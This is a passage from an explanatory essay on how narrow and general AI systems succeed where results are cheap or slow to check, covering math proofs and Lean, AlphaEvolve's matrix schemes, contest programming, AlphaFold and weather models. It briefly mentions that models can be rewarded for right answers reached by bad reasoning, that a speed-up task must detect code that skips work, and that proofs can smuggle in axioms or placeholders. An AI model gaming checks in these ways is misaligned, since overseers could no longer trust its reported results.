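If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt has *A* = 0.75 and becomes more probable, while each wrong one has *A* = −0.25 and becomes less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works only on problems that the model solves some of the time. AlphaProof similarly concentrated on statements at the edge of its ability.

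Comparing a number with an answer key takes almost no computation, but it is only a proxy check for sound reasoning, because a model can reach the right number by a bad argument and still get the reward. Proofs often have no final number to compare. One solution is to reward Lean proofs, and another is to train a model to judge proofs in ordinary language. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes the second approach, in which a trained verifier helps the company's M3 model improve and select its proofs. M3 passed the human gold threshold on the 2025 Olympiad and the 2026 US Olympiad. A trained verifier is less reliable than Lean's kernel, but it can read any proof without translation.

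AlphaProof and the general models learned in much the same way, by making attempts and training on those that passed a check. The general models started with far more knowledge, including the mathematical literature, and could plan a whole argument in words before working out the details.

### The results of 2026

The first major result came in May, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had posed the question in 1946. According to the company's account in *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026), external mathematicians reviewed the proof. People did the checking that mattered, as they would for any other paper. *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (RoboRhythms, 2026) adds that the mathematician Will Sawin later refined the result.

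In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force.

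OpenAI ran groups of agents, copies of a model that can act and use tools, and gave some groups the claim to prove and others its negation. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, which could exchange messages, run code and read stored web pages. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the effort began, having written some 130 billion tokens (word fragments). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

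Cook estimates that formalising the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, assuming that a research page takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page. The comparison with 17 hours is rough, since 10,000 agents can do a lot in an hour and OpenAI doesn't say how much computing was involved. Even so, a general model had removed most of the human labour from the time-consuming part of the check.

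Two days later the European Mathematical Society called the announcement a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved" (*EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement*, 2026). OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. The independence of OpenAI's work is also disputed, because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on related problems, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this, although it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. In November the two mathematicians announced their own solution, which Understanding AI describes as stronger.

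OpenAI followed in October with more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, which Understanding AI counts as 706 significant results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. People must check the remaining roughly 400 by reading them. Within two days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after experts found a significant error, and it later corrected others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but worries about the ones without Lean proofs.

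An average result used the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium assistant. The model also failed on thousands of problems that OpenAI hasn't published, so nobody outside the company can work out its success rate, or how much reasoning each success took once the failures are counted. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to release the failures too.

Later that month OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium problem is to put the theory on a rigorous footing and then prove that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. Five physicists examined the Lean version, which is about a million lines long, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint, though they said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page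 proof in ordinary language. The mass gap remains open, and Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed on 20 November. The next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Sutherland's records show that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize.

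### What Lean leaves unchecked

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but only a person who understands the problem can judge whether that statement is the intended one. This is easy to get wrong. In Lean's whole numbers from 0 upwards, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a mathematician expects. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists two further gaps. An author can add an axiom that assumes what the theorem should prove, or leave a placeholder in the middle of a proof. Software detects both easily.

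The best protection is to settle the statement before anyone looks for a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that had already added a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to Mathlib. Checkers automatically compared Alpöge's theorem with that statement and found that they matched. They also ran their programs on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

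Yang–Mills had no such ready-made statement. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the five physicists (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) write that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. On 25 November they released the rest of OpenAI's material, including the long written proof, and marked each item as unassessed.

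Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, rejects the claim that this solves half of the Millennium problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description excludes "weak existence" unless further techniques establish the properties of the resulting theory. Woit argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence, which means showing that a series of approximations must have some limit while establishing little about what that limit is like. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Witten, is one of the five physicists who accepted the formal result, so even people who know the problem's wording well can disagree about what the proof achieves, and running Lean again can't settle the disagreement.

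A written paper can also differ from the code that is supposed to verify it. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that this had happened with Navier–Stokes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but the successful Lean check doesn't verify the proof in the paper.

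The newer Navier–Stokes paper by Alpöge and Buckmaster has a more basic gap. It claims that a fluid can break down with no outside force, but the proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not released when Hindustan Times reported on it. According to the same article, nobody outside the two teams had confirmed the formal statement of either November result, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate contradicts this for the Riemann Hypothesis.

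These problems are narrower than the ones that self-play left in KataGo. Nobody has found a false step that Lean's kernel accepted in these proofs. The disputes are about the few lines that state a theorem, or about how two documents relate. Examining these takes experts, but they don't have to read a million lines of code. The Yang–Mills physicists needed about two weeks.

### General models and dedicated provers

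The case against the first claim depends on whether the models behind these results were general, and the developers have been clearer about some models than others. OpenAI called the Erdős model general-purpose. It describes the Navier–Stokes model only as a new internal model with unprecedented results on its benchmarks, "including mathematics". This suggests a general model, since there would be little reason to test a system built only for mathematics on other benchmarks, but OpenAI doesn't say so outright. Infobae reports that the same model produced the October manuscripts. The Yang–Mills proof also came from unreleased models, about which OpenAI has published little.

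Claude is a general model, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement didn't specify which version he used. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work, though he says Claude outpaced him near the end, so his result is evidence about what an expert and a general model can do together.

Some of these models may have had extra training in mathematics. That wouldn't make them narrow in the way AlphaProof is, as long as they can still follow instructions to do unrelated tasks. But it is unclear how much of their success came from broad knowledge and how much from specialised practice.

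Specialised systems are still competitive at Olympiad level, and companies still develop dedicated provers. Harmonic released one called Aristotle in October 2025, and another company, Axiom, launched the same month, according to a timeline by Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Some language models are also specialised for mathematics, such as DeepSeek-Math-V2, which MiniMax credits as the first open-source model to reach gold level.

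Beyond that standard, a fair comparison is hard. The public leaderboard run by Lean includes both kinds of system, but its organisers usually drop a problem if Aristotle can solve it with a single query. This makes the test harder and puts Aristotle at a disadvantage, because it tends to fail the problems that remain. It also shows that Aristotle is good enough for the organisers to use as a filter. None of the five big results of 2026 came from a dedicated prover, but the companies that produced them also had far more computing power than most specialist laboratories.

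The cost formula helps explain why a small prover might lose its lead on research problems. AlphaProof needs little compute to make and check each guess. But if a proof needs a new idea and hundreds of pages of argument, so few guesses may succeed that the low compute per guess doesn't help. A general model uses more compute per attempt but can draw on work from across mathematics. The Yang–Mills proof, for example, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Although mathematics is a closed task, in that the statement determines whether a proof is right, knowing what others have tried still makes a proof much easier to find.

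The first claim of the hypothesis therefore fails here in its simple form. Easy checking let a narrow system succeed first, but general models could use the same check, both in training and to confirm their results. They also made checking easier by taking over the translation into Lean. Even the narrow system's success depended partly on a general model, since AlphaProof relied on Gemini for its millions of training problems.

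## Algorithms and contest programming: two kinds of system on the same problems

Narrow and general systems have rarely worked on the same research problem in mathematics, but computing offers closer comparisons. Google DeepMind has used both kinds of system to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, and the same check, which is exact, applies to the results of both. In contest programming, OpenAI has compared a model specialised for one contest with a later model that wasn't.

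### Why fewer multiplications matter

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and neural networks, computer graphics and scientific simulations all spend much of their time multiplying matrices. The school method needs 8 multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices, *A* and *B*. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 7. Two of his seven products are

*m*₁ = *a*₁₁ (*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) and *m*₂ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂) *b*₂₂.

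When we add them, the two *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ terms cancel, leaving *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, the top right entry of the answer. Strassen saves a multiplication because several of his products are used in more than one entry.

His method uses extra additions, so it isn't worth using when each matrix holds only four numbers. It helps with large matrices, because each *a* and *b* can itself be a block of numbers, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them. The same method can be applied again inside each block, so multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the school method's 64. A method that takes 48 would save only 2% on 4 × 4 matrices. But a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be split into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and each block split again, for five rounds in all, so the saving compounds to about 10%.

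To check a proposed scheme, a computer multiplies out the brackets and compares the result with the definition of matrix multiplication. In the 4 × 4 case this means comparing 4,096 numbers, each of which must be exactly 0 or 1. If they all match, the scheme works for every pair of matrices. The comparison is almost instant, but it can't show that no shorter scheme exists. Nobody knows the minimum length even for 3 × 3 matrices.

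### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a single-player game. The game starts with the table of target numbers, and each move chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the table. The player tries to reach a table of zeros, which guarantees a correct scheme, in as few moves as possible.

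AlphaTensor, the system that plays this game, builds on AlphaZero. Chess and Go offer at most hundreds of moves per turn, but this game usually offers more than a trillion, so an untrained system would hardly ever finish. The researchers got around this by picking random moves and adding up their contributions to make practice tables with known solutions. AlphaTensor learned from 5 million of these as well as from its own games, and training took about a week. It is a narrow system because it can only break such tables into products.

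AlphaEvolve relies on general models instead. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop in which Gemini rewrites programs and an automatic score decides which ones survive:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. The starting program can be very crude.
2. The system picks an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with other successful programs and their scores.
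3. Gemini suggests changes to particular lines. A fast version of the model makes most of the suggestions, and a stronger one makes occasional better ones.
4. The system runs the changed program and scores it. It can start with easy tests, so that bad programs don't use up much computing.
5. The program goes into the database with its score. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, and the loop returns to step 2.

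For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for schemes, rather than writing the schemes directly. It started from a standard numerical method. The published example took 15 rounds of changes, which included adding random noise and penalising coefficients far from whole or half numbers. The scoring function rounds the coefficients before testing them, so a scheme that is only approximately right can't pass.

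### Forty-seven, forty-eight and forty-nine

AlphaTensor's scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices uses 47 multiplications, but it doesn't beat AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 because it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. The only numbers there are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so any term that appears twice vanishes. This allows cancellations that fail for ordinary numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 different schemes with 49 multiplications and none with fewer.

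AlphaEvolve's scheme uses complex numbers. It also gives correct answers for ordinary matrices, but one complex multiplication takes several ordinary ones. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed this drawback in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* by finding a change of coordinates that turns the scheme into one with ordinary fractions.

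| 4 × 4 scheme | Multiplications | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | any |
| Strassen's method, applied twice | 49 | any |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | modulo 2 only |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues | 48 | any in which it is possible to divide by 2 |

Novikov and colleagues present their 48-multiplication method as the first improvement on Strassen's 49 multiplications in this setting for 56 years. They acknowledge that methods with fewer multiplications already existed, but those can't be applied recursively to blocks, which makes them useless for large matrices. Dumas and colleagues mention an earlier announcement of a similar 48-multiplication result. Their follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), adds that the earlier scheme has no version without complex numbers.

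The same follow-up keeps the count at 48 multiplications but reduces rounding errors, which build up when a scheme is applied to blocks within blocks. Fawzi and colleagues had already found that the number of multiplications is only a proxy for speed. When they rewarded AlphaTensor for measured running time on a particular chip, it found schemes that ran faster than Strassen's despite using more additions. Those schemes did less well on other chips.

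AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known results for 13 other matrix sizes, but it and AlphaTensor weren't searching the same space. AlphaTensor could only use coefficients from a list that the researchers fixed in advance, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme needs complex numbers and the later version needs halves, so AlphaTensor couldn't have found either with that list. Fawzi and colleagues had named the fixed list as a limitation. Gemini could rewrite the search program itself, and I think that flexibility explains more of the result than any greater skill at AlphaTensor's task.

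### Better guesses make slower checks affordable

AlphaEvolve is hard to classify as narrow or general. It only accepts problems that a program can score, but a user can apply it to a new problem without retraining by writing a new description and scoring function, so it counts as general here. Its outputs are usually narrow, such as a program that only searches for matrix schemes.

Comparing AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, helps to show what the general models contribute. FunSearch used a similar loop with small language models trained only on code. It needed millions of suggestions, so each check had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, and larger models didn't help. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions and can use around 100 hours of computing to check each one, as the cost formula predicts when suggestions improve.

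Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaEvolve to see which ones mattered. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when they used only a small language model, and also when they started every prompt from the same initial program, which kept the system from building on its earlier successes. Both the model's knowledge and the repeated checking contributed.

### Open problems and Google's own computers

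The team then tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics where the goal is to find an object with the best possible score. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the matched answers may already be the best possible. Some improvements were tiny, such as fitting 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, all touching it, when the previous record was 592. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems that led to new results and advised on how to set them up, so the 20% isn't a success rate for open problems in general.

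Wei observes that a search like this can be seen as "overfitting" to a single problem. In machine learning, overfitting normally means that a system does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. That doesn't matter for the sphere arrangement, because the search is trained on the only problem it needs to solve, and the resulting program can be useless for everything else.

This stops being true when a program has to handle cases that haven't come up yet, as it does in most of Google's engineering problems. One of these problems was deciding which machine in a data centre should run each new job. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are idle wastes capacity. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines, using a simulator that replays past workloads. Google tested the formula on more recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and then deployed it.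 According to Novikov and colleagues, it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator.

This is also one of the few direct comparisons with a narrow alternative. The team considered a system trained for the job with deep reinforcement learning, but AlphaEvolve's formula performed better, and engineers could read and debug it.

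Novikov and colleagues report three other results from Google's systems:

- AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix operation in Gemini's training by 23% on average, which cut the total training time by 1%. The team used half of the matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half for testing.
- It made a widely used step in language models, known as attention, run 32% faster in one setup. Random tests guided the search, but human experts had to confirm that the final code was right for every input.
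- It removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit. Other design software found the same improvement independently.

Google DeepMind's later account, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes several cases in which the system improved narrow AI models. A network for planning the flow of electricity through a grid found a workable solution 14% of the time before AlphaEvolve's changes and more than 88% of the time after them. Outside researchers haven't confirmed most of these figures, although Google's customers can now try the system themselves. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited preview for them, and Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026.

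### A contest strategy written by hand

In a programming contest, competitors write a program to solve each problem, and the organisers run it on hidden tests. The tests take little time, but the number of submissions is limited. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, allows 50 per problem. A computer can generate thousands of programs for a problem, so it has to choose which few to submit.

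Early contest-programming systems relied on making many guesses at each problem. DeepMind's AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem and used a hand-designed procedure to choose ten. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a similar approach that OpenAI took to the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). OpenAI built its system, o1-ioi, by giving the general model o1 further training on programming problems and adding a strategy that people had designed for the contest.

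1. It split each problem into its subtasks, which earn points separately, and wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model wrote 256 test inputs for each subtask, along with programs to check that the inputs were valid.
3. The system ran every candidate on these inputs and grouped together the candidates that always gave the same outputs. Programs that agree on everything are probably using equivalent methods.
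4. It ranked the groups, partly by how they did on the public example tests and partly by a learned score. Then it submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtasks.

Under the contest's rules, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, about the middle of the field. Choosing the 50 submissions at random would have earned about 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection strategy, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi had written many of the programs it needed for gold but couldn't identify them.

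The later model, o3, had no strategy designed for the contest. OpenAI gave it each whole problem, generated 1,024 programs, and used a very simple rule to select 50 to submit per problem, taking those on which the model had used the most compute. o3 scored 395.64.

o3 did well partly because it had learned to check its own work. For some problems it wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared the two programs' answers on small inputs. OpenAI's engineers had built a version of this into o1-ioi by hand, but o3 learned it through reinforcement learning. Being able to make reliable checks is a big advantage when official ones are scarce.

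OpenAI also estimated ratings on Codeforces, a contest website, and these help to separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of the model:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi without the selection strategy | 1807 |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

The hand-designed strategy added about 400 points to the older model's score. Without the strategy, the newer model scored 510 points higher than the older model had with it.

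Such strategies can still be useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems by combining a freely downloadable general model, gpt-oss-120b, with a procedure much like o1-ioi's. The procedure generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and takes turns submitting from them. A good strategy can apparently make up for a weaker model, but none of these papers measured how much it would add to o3.

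General models soon scored above gold-medal level. At the 2025 World Finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. Google DeepMind reported that a version of Gemini Deep Think solved 10.

A contest program only has to run fast enough to pass. In one Anthropic task, Claude models are scored on how much they speed up code that trains an AI model. By the company's own figures, the best speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Even small improvements raise the score, but the test also has to confirm that the faster code still does the same job, since skipping part of the work would save time too.

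### Unequal dates, budgets and human help

None of these comparisons isolates the difference between narrow and general systems. Algorithms from AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve had to pass the same exact check, but AlphaEvolve came three years later and used much newer language models. Novikov and colleagues compared it with the best published results but didn't rerun AlphaTensor with the same computing budget or a wider choice of coefficients.

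OpenAI compared o1-ioi and o3 on the same six problems with the same submission limit, but o1-ioi competed live, while OpenAI tested o3 later, after more reinforcement learning and with newer training data. The company says that the contest took place after o3's training data ended and that it searched for leaked problems. o3's smaller number of programs doesn't show that it used less computing, since it may have spent much longer on each one. And o1-ioi is a general model with extra training, so its defeat is evidence about hand-designed specialisation, not about narrow systems built from scratch. The ICPC results and Anthropic's task don't include a narrow system.

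Researchers have matched computing budgets more carefully among systems of the same kind. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve and compares it with two others, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, under the same settings and budgets. CodeEvolve did better on 6 of 9 problems. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on 5 of 9, but that comparison used AlphaEvolve's published scores. All of these systems use general language models, so we can't infer how a narrow system would have done, even from the matched comparison.

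Human effort is harder to equalise than computing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system produced valid solutions. Each check may take seconds once the scoring function exists, but a comparison should also count those months of work. AlphaTensor's designers did comparable work when they turned matrix multiplication into a game. People can apply a general model to a new problem without retraining it, but somebody still has to work out what a good answer is and write a program to check for one.

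## Protein structure and weather: narrow systems trained on archives of measurements

Narrow systems have overtaken the best earlier methods at predicting protein structure and weather, although predictions in both fields are slow to check. Testing a single predicted protein structure in the laboratory can take years, and a forecast can't be checked until the weather arrives. These systems therefore can't rely on the approach used by AlphaEvolve, which can make thousands of attempts at a problem because a program scores each one. Instead, they were trained on archives of measurements until their first predictions for new cases were good enough to use.

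### Why one structure could take years

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, or *residues* once they are in the chain. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the residues is now quick, but finding the shape takes slow laboratory work, such as growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. One structure takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which counts about 100,000 unique proteins with known structures, against billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins.

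A computer can't find a protein's structure by trying every possible shape. Hassabis cites an estimate of 10^300 possible shapes for a typical protein, although a real protein folds within milliseconds. Biologists also had no faithful simulator of folding. Jumper and colleagues explain that simulating the forces between the atoms takes too much computation even for moderate-sized proteins, and that the physics in the simulations isn't accurate enough.

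### What replaced the cheap check

AlphaFold's developers had the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 170,000 solved structures. These cover about 100,000 different proteins, because laboratories have solved many proteins more than once. A computer can compare a predicted structure with a recorded one almost instantly. In *Starting at Go*, a commentary on a prize for AlphaFold, Rothman (2023) stresses how much the system owed to the experimenters who filled the archive.

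Evolution has produced a much larger archive, the protein sequences of different species. Species carry slightly different versions of the same protein, and if two residues touch in the folded shape, a change in one often comes with a matching change in the other. If residue 12 has a positive charge and residue 87 a negative one, and in some species the charges are swapped, the two residues probably sit side by side, although they are 75 places apart on the chain. Comparing sequences in this way is useful even when none of the proteins' shapes are known. One of the databases that AlphaFold searches covers 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families.

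A system can do well on an archive by memorising it, so researchers also needed fresh cases. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has provided them every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the laboratory results. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved only slowly until 2016, and entrants still could not predict difficult proteins accurately. CASP is a strict test, but it produces new cases far too slowly to train a system on. In the 2020 round, assessors scored AlphaFold 2 on 87 protein domains, which are sections of a protein that fold more or less independently.

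### How AlphaFold 2 builds a structure

AlphaFold 2 is a narrow system whose designers built a good deal of geometry and biology into the network. It turns a sequence into a structure in four stages.

1. **Gather.** The system searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position. It also looks for solved structures of similar proteins, though it can manage without them.
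2. **Relate.** The network keeps another table with an entry for every pair of residues, and passes information back and forth between the two tables through 48 blocks of layers. If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The network therefore uses two sides of each such triangle to correct the third.
3. **Place.** The next part of the network treats each residue as a loose rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network moves and turns them until they form a structure.
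4. **Repeat.** The result goes back into the network for further rounds of refinement.

For training, the developers used structures released up to April 2018. The main score looks at the protein from each residue in turn. It lines up the predicted residue *k* with the real one, then measures how far every atom *i* is from its proper place. The network learns to reduce the average, over all *k* and *i*, of

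min(*d*, distance between the predicted and true positions of atom *i*, as seen from residue *k*)

where *d* is a cap on how much any one atom can count. The cap keeps a few distant, badly misplaced atoms from dominating the score.

Jumper and colleagues then had the trained network predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins, mostly without known shapes, and kept its most confident predictions. They trained a new network from scratch on a mix of examples, three-quarters of them from these predictions. This improved accuracy considerably, even though no laboratory had checked the new examples. One likely reason is that the new network saw only fragments of the proteins and fewer related sequences, so it had to reach the same answers from less information. The method relied on the first network's own confidence estimates, unlike AlphaZero's practice games, which had exact results.

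At CASP14, the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. Hassabis says that experimenters needed an average error below 1 ångström for a prediction to be useful. On a larger set of 3,144 newer structures with no close match in the training data, AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 ångströms.

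AlphaFold takes about a minute on one graphics chip to predict the structure of a protein with 384 residues. It raised the share of right answers in the cost formula enough that many biologists can use a prediction without first paying for an experiment to check it. It also estimates how accurate its prediction is for each residue, which helps biologists decide where an experiment is still worth the money. These estimates track the real accuracy fairly well (a correlation of 0.76 across 10,795 protein chains), but they are a proxy check and can be wrong.

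AlphaFold 2 is substantially less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences in its archives, while having more than 100 adds little accuracy. It is also less accurate for proteins that get their shape mostly from contact with other proteins.

### Molecules unlike those in the archive

Later systems such as AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein fits together with other molecules, including the small ones that make up most drugs. Researchers call this *co-folding*. Conventional *docking* software takes a protein's shape as given and fits the small molecule into it. Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that co-folding models generally did better than docking programs.

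That comparison doesn't show whether the models have learned the chemistry or are recalling similar cases. To test this, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses (*Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, 2025). It contains 2,600 complexes that laboratories published after the models' training data ended, sorted by how closely they resemble that data. A prediction counts as a success if the small molecule is within 2 ångströms of its true position and its contacts with the protein are mostly right (Polaris, *Runs N' Poses*, 2025).

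The models were AlphaFold 3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, according to PREreview, a site for reviews of unpublished papers. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* reports that their accuracy fell almost linearly as the complexes became less similar to the models' training data, reaching about 20% for the most unusual ones. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise. The gradual decline and the remaining 20% success rate suggest that they also generalise a little, but a chemist looking for a new kind of drug works mostly with complexes unlike the training data.

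A newer test gave better results. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* compares AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, on one protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Each model placed more than half of the small molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, again on structures newer than its training data. The models sometimes placed the molecule correctly even when they got the protein's shape wrong. They were worse at rejecting molecules that don't bind, which matters when companies screen thousands of candidates. Because the structural test used only one protein, it doesn't show whether newer models have closed the gap on unfamiliar proteins.

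### An archive that is partly a simulation

For decades, forecasting centres have simulated the weather by using supercomputers to solve the equations that describe how air, heat and moisture move. The leading system, which belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is far more useful than any simulation of a folding protein, though it only approximates the real atmosphere.

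This simulator partly produced the archive that AI systems learn from. Stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps, especially over the oceans and high in the atmosphere. ECMWF fills them by running a forecasting model over past dates and repeatedly adjusting it to fit the observations, a process called *reanalysis*. The result, ERA5, is a complete hourly record of the world's weather going back decades.

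GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system, learned from 39 years of ERA5. It takes two maps of the atmosphere, one for now and one for six hours ago, and predicts the map for six hours ahead (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*). It then treats its prediction as the current weather and predicts the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Each map has about a million grid points with 227 values at each, or about 236 million numbers. The network has 36.7 million parameters, about an eightieth as many as AlphaProof.

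Training reduced the average squared difference between GraphCast's predicted maps and the ERA5 maps. The developers first trained it on single steps, then gradually extended this to 12 steps, or three days, so that it learned to keep its own errors from building up.

At four maps a day, 39 years of weather comes to about 57,000 maps, while AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. A weather model can't add to its archive by practising. Every new forecast is checked within days at no extra cost, because weather services measure the weather anyway. But these measurements add only four maps a day, so the model has to learn almost entirely from past weather.

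GraphCast can beat a simulator despite being trained on the output of one, probably because that output was combined with observations. Wherever the observations disagreed with the simulator, reanalysis moved the map towards what had really happened, and GraphCast learned to predict the corrected maps. Lam and colleagues also suggest that the data contain patterns that are hard to write as equations. They still describe GraphCast as a complement to physical forecasting, not a replacement for it, since the training data depend on a physical model.

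### From a single forecast to a range

GraphCast's forecasts become blurry after several days because it was trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass on either side of a port, and the port will get winds of 40 metres per second in one case and 10 in the other. A forecast of 40 has a squared error of 0 or 900, which averages 450. A forecast of 25 has a squared error of 225 in both cases. Training therefore favours a forecast of 25, even though the wind will be either 40 or 10.

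GenCast (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) produces separate scenarios instead. At each step, it starts with random noise and repeatedly refines it into a plausible map of the weather 12 hours ahead, based on the two previous maps. Different noise leads to a different forecast, so running the system 50 times gives an *ensemble* of 50 forecasts. If a storm reaches the port in 30 of them, the estimated risk is 60%.

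Price and colleagues judged the ensembles with a standard measure, the continuous ranked probability score:

E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X′*|

Here *y* is what happened, *X* and *X′* are scenarios drawn independently from the ensemble, and E is the average. A lower score is better. In the storm example, an ensemble split evenly between 10 and 40 scores 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 whichever way the storm goes, while the single forecast of 25 scores 15.

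| | GraphCast | GenCast |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | ERA5, 1979–2017 | ERA5, 1979–2018 |
| Length of forecast | 10 days | 15 days |
| Time on one Google AI chip | under a minute | about 8 minutes per scenario |
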